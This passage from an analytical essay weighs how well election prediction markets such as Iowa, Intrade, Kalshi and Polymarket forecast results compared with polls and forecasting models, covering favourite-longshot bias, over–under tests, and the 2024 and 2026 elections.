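Rothschild was right that a fair comparison should allow both sides a correction. His formula came from earlier elections, so he can't have chosen it to suit 2008. But 74 races in one year are much less evidence than 74 separate elections, because state results move together. If the national vote had shifted by a few points, many of the uncertain states would have shifted with it. He acknowledged the problem, treating his standard errors as a lower bound, and argued that each race still reflects a separate decision about how to weigh the evidence.

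The same problem affects the size of the correction. In hindsight, the best multiplier for 2008 was 2.72, which would have turned a price of 0.85 into 0.998. All the forecasts Rothschild examined in this way, including those from polls, would have scored better if they had been more confident. But even forecasts that allowed for the right amount of risk would be expected to look too cautious in a year without a large national surprise, and the same caution would help their scores in a year with one.

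Debiasing the Iowa prices also probably would not have made them as accurate as the polls. Applying the 1.64 formula to the average price of each eventual winner from 1992 to 2004 gives 69, 82, 50 and 58 percent, while the win probabilities based on polls averaged 78, 92, 57 and 69 percent. These corrected prices are approximate, since the formula should be applied day by day, but the correction seems to close only about a third of the gap. The opposite result in 2008 may be due partly to Intrade being a different market and partly to the year.

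The correction does not help a reader who takes a listed price as a probability, and the popular claim was about the uncorrected prices that people see. Rothschild found that in 2008 such a reader would have done slightly better with FiveThirtyEight.

### Does the bias appear in other election markets?

The Iowa researchers dispute that their prices have this bias. Berg and Rietz (2019), in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market*, argued that one must judge probabilities by how often events happen across many markets, not by single outcomes. If prices are calibrated, contracts selling for 70 cents pay off 70 percent of the time. They found no longshot bias in the Iowa markets. At intermediate horizons they found signs of overconfidence, which pushes prices too far from 50 cents, the opposite of the bias Erikson and Wlezien had diagnosed.

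This is a serious objection to a diagnosis based on four campaigns, but it doesn't show that the prices reflected all the available information. Prices can be calibrated on average without reflecting polls that would have made them more accurate. Berg and Rietz themselves reported that data from outside the market revealed some inefficiency at intermediate horizons.

Page and Clemen (2013) found a different pattern on Intrade. In forecasts of events at least a month away, prices were too high for longshots and too low for favourites, but only well before the outcome. Page and Clemen suggested that traders value a payment less when they have to wait for it, much as in Rothschild's example.

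The newer exchanges have far more data, and most of it suggests a longshot bias in politics. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined trades on Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Political prices on both were too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, a 70-cent price about a week before the outcome corresponded to a chance of roughly 83 percent, close to the 81 percent that the 1.64 formula gives.

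In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that political bets bought below 10 cents on Polymarket lost 16 percent when every contract was weighted equally and 46 percent when every dollar was. Bets bought at 90 cents or more earned 1.0 or 1.4 percent, depending on the weighting. Across all topics, cheap contracts lost money on average, but they gained 4 percent when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts and gave each event equal weight.

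Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) also studied Kalshi in *Makers and Takers*, but found a much smaller bias in politics than Le did. They looked at prices from the last ten days before a market closed. Their fitted line implies that a 5-cent political contract won about 3 percent of the time, a heavy average loss for buyers, while a 70-cent contract won about 70 percent of the time. The slope of that line was not statistically significant.

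Weighting probably explains much of the disagreement. Le counted every contract traded, so a few heavily traded elections had a large influence, and the bias was far stronger in large trades than in small ones. Bürgi and colleagues gave busy and quiet markets the same weight per day. A week before an election, the two methods' estimates of a 70-cent favourite's chance of winning differ by 13 points.

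## Whether market prices add information to polls and models

A market price can add information to a poll projection even when it is the less accurate forecast. Suppose the projection is 2 points too high for a candidate and the price is 3 points too low. The average of the two is only half a point too low.

How much a worse forecast helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the better one. Take two unbiased forecasts with typical errors of 2 and 3 points, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The combination with the smallest squared error gives the worse forecast this weight:

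weight = (2² − r × 2 × 3) ÷ (2² + 3² − 2 × r × 2 × 3)

If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the weight is 4/13, or 31 percent, and the typical error of the combination falls from 2 points to about 1.7. If r is two-thirds, the weight is zero and the worse forecast adds nothing. So market prices whose errors mostly match the polls' errors add little to the polls, even if the prices are fairly accurate.

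Most comparisons between the Iowa market and the polls measured only which was closer to the result. Rothschild's regression for 2008 was an exception. It found that debiased prices contained information that the polls lacked. Erikson and Wlezien had tried a simpler test a year before Rothschild's.

### The over–under test

Erikson and Wlezien imagined a bookmaker who offers even-money bets on whether the incumbent party's vote will end up over or under the poll projection. A gambler bets "over" when the Iowa vote-share price is above the projection and "under" when it is below. If prices contain nothing useful beyond the polls, the gambler should win half the time.

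When the line came from the latest poll, the gambler won 58 percent of the bets. The price could help a forecaster even though it was closer to the result than the projection on only about 45 percent of days. On 14 percent of days, traders moved the price in the right direction but overshot the result by so much that the projection was closer. A forecaster who adjusted the projection slightly towards the price would have been more accurate on those days too.

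But much of this advantage came from traders ignoring the occasional odd poll, and averaging does that as well. When the bookmaker used a seven-day average of projections, the gambler won only 52 percent of the time.

The results also varied a lot between elections. These figures use the latest poll:

| Election | Days when the price was on the correct side of the projection |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 33% |
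| 1992 | 41% |
| 1996 | 77% |
| 2000 | 79% |
| 2004 | 58% |

In 1996 traders expected Bill Clinton to do worse than the projections implied, and he did. In 2000 and 2004, when the projection was far from 50–50, the market price was usually nearer to even, and both elections were close. Traders may have known something about those races, but anyone who habitually predicted close elections would also have done well.

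In the 1992 campaign, outside information may have made the market's forecast worse. George H. W. Bush got about 46.5 percent of the two-party vote, far below the 56 percent in Ray Fair's economic forecast. If traders relied on that forecast, they used outside information, as they are supposed to in theory, and still ended up further from the result than the polls. Nobody recorded why the traders bought Bush contracts.

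Erikson and Wlezien also checked whether prices anticipated changes in the polls. If traders can foresee shifts in opinion, the polls should later move towards the price. The polls moved in the market's direction 50.1 percent of the time over the following week and 46.3 percent over two weeks, which is no better than chance.

The over–under test records the direction of the disagreement but not its size. A price that is right on the few occasions when it differs greatly from the polls could be useful even if it is right only 52 percent of the time overall. Five elections are also too few to distinguish 52 percent from, say, 60. Still, the results show little sign of the foresight that people had credited to the market.

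A second version of the test used the winner-take-all market, with the bookmaker setting odds from the polls. The gambler won 13 percent of the time and got back barely half the money staked. These heavy losses add no evidence beyond the earlier accuracy result, because a price can't overshoot an outcome of 0 or 1. The test also used uncorrected prices, so it can't show whether debiased prices would have added information to the polls.

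### Betting before and after opinion polls

A proper test would estimate the weight that polls and prices each deserve in a single equation, but that requires more elections than the Iowa market had covered. In their 2012 article, Erikson and Wlezien therefore added older betting markets. They used prices from Wall Street's outdoor "curb" market for 1880 to 1960, London bookmakers' odds for 1976 to 1988, and Iowa, Tradesports and Intrade prices for 1992 to 2008. They had no prices for 1964, 1968 or 1972.

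These bets paid on the winner, so Erikson and Wlezien had to relate a probability to a vote share. They converted each price into log odds, ln(price ÷ (1 − price)), which is 0 at 50 cents, 1.1 at 75 cents and 2.2 at 90 cents. They fitted a straight line to predict the Democratic share of the two-party vote from the log odds, and a similar line to predict it from the average of the final week's polls. The typical errors below are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

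| Period | Forecast | Elections | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1932 | Prices | 14 | 2.30 |
| 1936–2008 | Prices | 16 | 4.36 |
| 1936–2008 | Polls | 19 | 2.72 |
| 1952–2008 | Prices | 12 | 2.30 |
| 1952–2008 | Polls | 15 | 1.39 |

In the elections before scientific polling (first row), bettors had the wrong favourite in only one of 14 (1916), and their odds predicted the vote about as accurately as polls did later. The previous election's result did not help to explain the prices, so bettors were not just copying it. This is good evidence that betting markets can gather scattered information when nobody has done a survey.

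Once polls existed, bettors seem to have followed them. The log odds in the betting markets correlated at .86 with the polls but only .65 with the vote. In 1948, when the polls wrongly showed Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman, Dewey's price was 89 cents. Polls and prices both improved as forecasts after that year, but the polls remained more accurate.

Erikson and Wlezien then fitted equations with both predictors:

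- 1936–2008: vote = 17.99 + 1.39 × polls − 1.54 × log odds
- 1952–2008: vote = 9.35 + 0.81 × polls + 0.11 × log odds

If prices added useful information, their coefficient should be clearly positive. In the longer period it is negative and just short of statistical significance (standard error 0.77), so for any given poll result, candidates with higher prices did slightly worse. In the later period it is close to zero (standard error 0.64). Erikson and Wlezien concluded that prices "add nothing to election prediction beyond polls".

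That conclusion is too strong to draw from 12 elections. A rough 95 percent interval for the later coefficient runs from about −1.3 to 1.6. For a fixed poll result, raising the price from 50 to 75 cents could therefore lower the predicted vote share by as much as 1.5 points or raise it by as much as 1.7. The polls' typical error was 1.4 points, so this test might not have detected an effect even if prices were quite useful or quite harmful.

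Erikson and Wlezien themselves called this "a hard test," and it puts markets at a disadvantage for other reasons too. Polls and prices in the later period have a correlation of about .9, so there are few disagreements to learn from. The prices come from very different markets, and some may be weeks old. The equation also uses the price of a win to predict the margin, although bettors might be equally sure of a 4-point win and a 10-point win. Most importantly, there is little anyone can add to final polls. Traders' supposed advantage lies months earlier, and Erikson and Wlezien had no early prices for most of these elections.

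### Hundreds of elections instead of a dozen

To get a larger sample, Vaughan Williams and Reade (2016), in *Forecasting Elections*, looked beyond presidential races. They collected 19,277 poll observations from 394 American elections, including state, Senate, House, governor's and primary contests. They also collected Iowa Electronic Markets prices for 38 elections and prices from the exchanges Intrade and Betfair. They first counted how often each source had the eventual winner ahead, without adjusting the polls.

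| Source | Correct, all elections | Correct, presidential |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 71.0% | 76.8% (2004 and 2008) |
| Iowa vote-share market | 83.5% | 85.2% (2000 to 2008) |
| Iowa winner-take-all market | 79.8% | 72.3% (2000 to 2008) |
| Intrade | 84.0% | 88.1% (2008) |
| Betfair | 85.5% | 99.8% (2008) |

The markets' better scores are hard to compare with the polls' because Vaughan Williams and Reade scored each source on a different set of elections. Most of the Iowa vote-share data comes from three presidential races, while the polls include primaries and House contests, which are probably harder to call. Betfair's 99.8 percent comes from a single election in which Barack Obama was the favourite almost throughout. In presidential races, the Iowa winner-take-all market did worse than the polls, though its record includes the 2000 election, which the polls' record omits.

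For their other tests, Erikson and Wlezien turned the polls into probabilities of winning, using only data available at the time. Over the whole sample, these probabilities passed a test of bias: candidates given a 70 percent chance won about 70 percent of the time. In the last week, though, the probabilities were too extreme.

Vaughan Williams and Reade also concluded that markets were far more precise. They gave the variance of the outcomes around the forecasts as 0.43 for corrected polls and 0.10 to 0.14 for the three winner markets. But a variable that is always 0 or 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The polls' figure is almost certainly a standard deviation, and squaring it gives a variance of about 0.19. The markets' variance is still lower, but by a much smaller margin. The difference in the elections covered could explain some of the remaining gap.

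A sample of 394 elections is a real improvement on five, although contests held on the same day share a national swing and often a polling error. The study would have been much more informative if it had compared every source on the same races.

### The 2024 election

The Iowa vote-share market did badly in 2024. Kamala Harris got about 49.2 percent of the two-party vote, so the late-September price of 54.5 cents was off by more than 5 points, while that week's raw polling average was off by about 2.4. The final national averages had Harris roughly one point ahead, an error of a little over 1 point in her two-party share, but it would be unfair to compare a September price with final polls.

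Gruca and Rietz also combined the bids and offers in both Iowa markets into a single forecast, which gave the Democrats 53.5 percent. This was more accurate than the price alone but less accurate than the polls. Only $1,949 had changed hands in the vote-share market in 16 months, and in late August one trader's unusually high bids distorted prices for some time. One outcome in a nearly dormant market is weak evidence about markets where people trade large sums.

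Those markets favoured Donald Trump, and many people took his victory as proof that betting beats polling. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) compared Polymarket's daily prices with raw polls and concluded that Polymarket was the better predictor, particularly in the swing states. The paper also noted that the Iowa Electronic Markets had favoured Harris.

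Their comparison repeats the mistake that Erikson and Wlezien criticized, in a worse form. They treated the percentage of respondents supporting Trump as his percentage chance of winning. Trump polled around 45 percent, so they read the polls as predicting his defeat. But when a sample includes undecided voters and minor candidates, both candidates in a close race can poll below 50 percent, and this method would then predict that both lose. Even a poll with Trump ahead of Harris by 48 to 46 would be read as predicting his defeat. The study covers one national result and seven swing states, all of which Trump won.

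Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied over 2,500 political markets on the Iowa exchange, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the campaign. On election eve, 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. These figures rank the exchanges fairly only if their markets were equally hard to predict. Many of the contracts must also have depended on the same few results, so there were far fewer than 2,500 independent outcomes.

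In their abstract, Clinton and Huang compare the exchanges with each other, not with raw or projected polls. They found that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and that opportunities for a riskless profit peaked in the final two weeks. When two prices for the same event differ, at least one doesn't reflect something that traders elsewhere know. Daily price changes also tended to reverse or were only weakly related, which suggests that some of the movement was noise. Noisy prices can still improve a forecast, but averaging them would work better than following each jump.

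The best case for markets in 2024 comes from a comparison with forecasting models. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used data supplied by Kalshi and scored daily forecasts from October 4 onward by squared error, where lower is better. In the national race, the four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the models of Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist scored between 0.241 and 0.252. In all seven swing states, Kalshi also beat the models that published state forecasts, and it beat FiveThirtyEight and The Economist in 19 Senate races.

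This is a fairer contest, because the models had already turned the polls into forecasts. But the national gap is less impressive than it looks. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day scores 0.25 whoever wins. The markets' scores match a steady forecast of 57 to 59 percent for Trump, and the models' scores match one of about 50 or 51 percent. The markets therefore gave Trump's victory only about 1.15 times the probability that the models did. If Harris had won, the models would have scored much better than the markets with the same forecasts.

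The swing states add little evidence because they all went the same way, and the Senate races shared some of the same polling errors. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi, 0.192 to 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi opened those markets only six days before the election, and traders bet less than $250,000 on them in total.

Crane and Strumpf have useful evidence on how a large market might add information. Kalshi customers with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. This answers Surowiecki's objection that no small group has enough money to set the price, at least for a market without Iowa's $500 limit. It doesn't show whether these traders had information missing from the models.

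The story of 2024's most famous bettor doesn't settle whether market prices add information to polls and models either. Polymarket's price for Trump rose in October while one person was placing very large bets through several accounts, and some commentators suspected manipulation. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) pointed out that he was pushing the price towards the eventual result and stood to make almost $50 million. But a reader in October couldn't tell whether the rise reflected knowledge or just confidence.

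### The midterms of 2022 and 2026

The markets did better than the models in 2024, but this did not continue a trend. In the 2022 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than Polymarket, PredictIt and two other sources of market forecasts, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*.

The November 2026 midterms offered a better test, with large legal markets and several competing models. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported that markets largely outperformed late raw polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that markets "performed no better than election forecasts" for most of the race. The markets pulled ahead near Election Day, as the forecasts and polls became out of date. Markets thus beat raw polls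 but roughly tied with projected ones, much as they had in the Iowa vote-share data.

FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting site, had the best score over the whole campaign in the Times analysis. Its founder, G. Elliott Morris, has an obvious interest in the comparison, but he concedes in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that markets beat his model on individual races in the final days.

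A single national result can settle little, as the forecasts for control of the House show. According to Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, his model gave the Democrats a 98 percent chance on the eve of the vote. Polymarket and Kalshi gave them about 94 percent, and other models ranged from 84 to 96 percent. The Democrats won easily. All of the forecasts had favored them, and the market prices fell within the range of the models.

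The markets were also less confident of the Democrats than the leading models were in both 2024 and 2026, which helped the markets' scores in 2024 but hurt them in 2026. The favourite-longshot bias could account for the difference in 2026, because it would pull a price down from 98 cents towards 94 whichever party was ahead. A price corrected for this bias might have matched the best model.

The individual races are more informative than control of the House because there are many of them, although they all took place on one night. Scoring each forecast separately still doesn't show how well a combination would have done. But the more accurate of two unbiased forecasts always gets some weight in the best combination, so prices probably added something to the published models in the last days of the 2026 campaign, when prices were more accurate. Part of that would come from newer information,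 since trading continues after the last polls come out. In September and October, when the models did at least as well, whether prices added anything depends on how often traders and modelers made the same mistakes.
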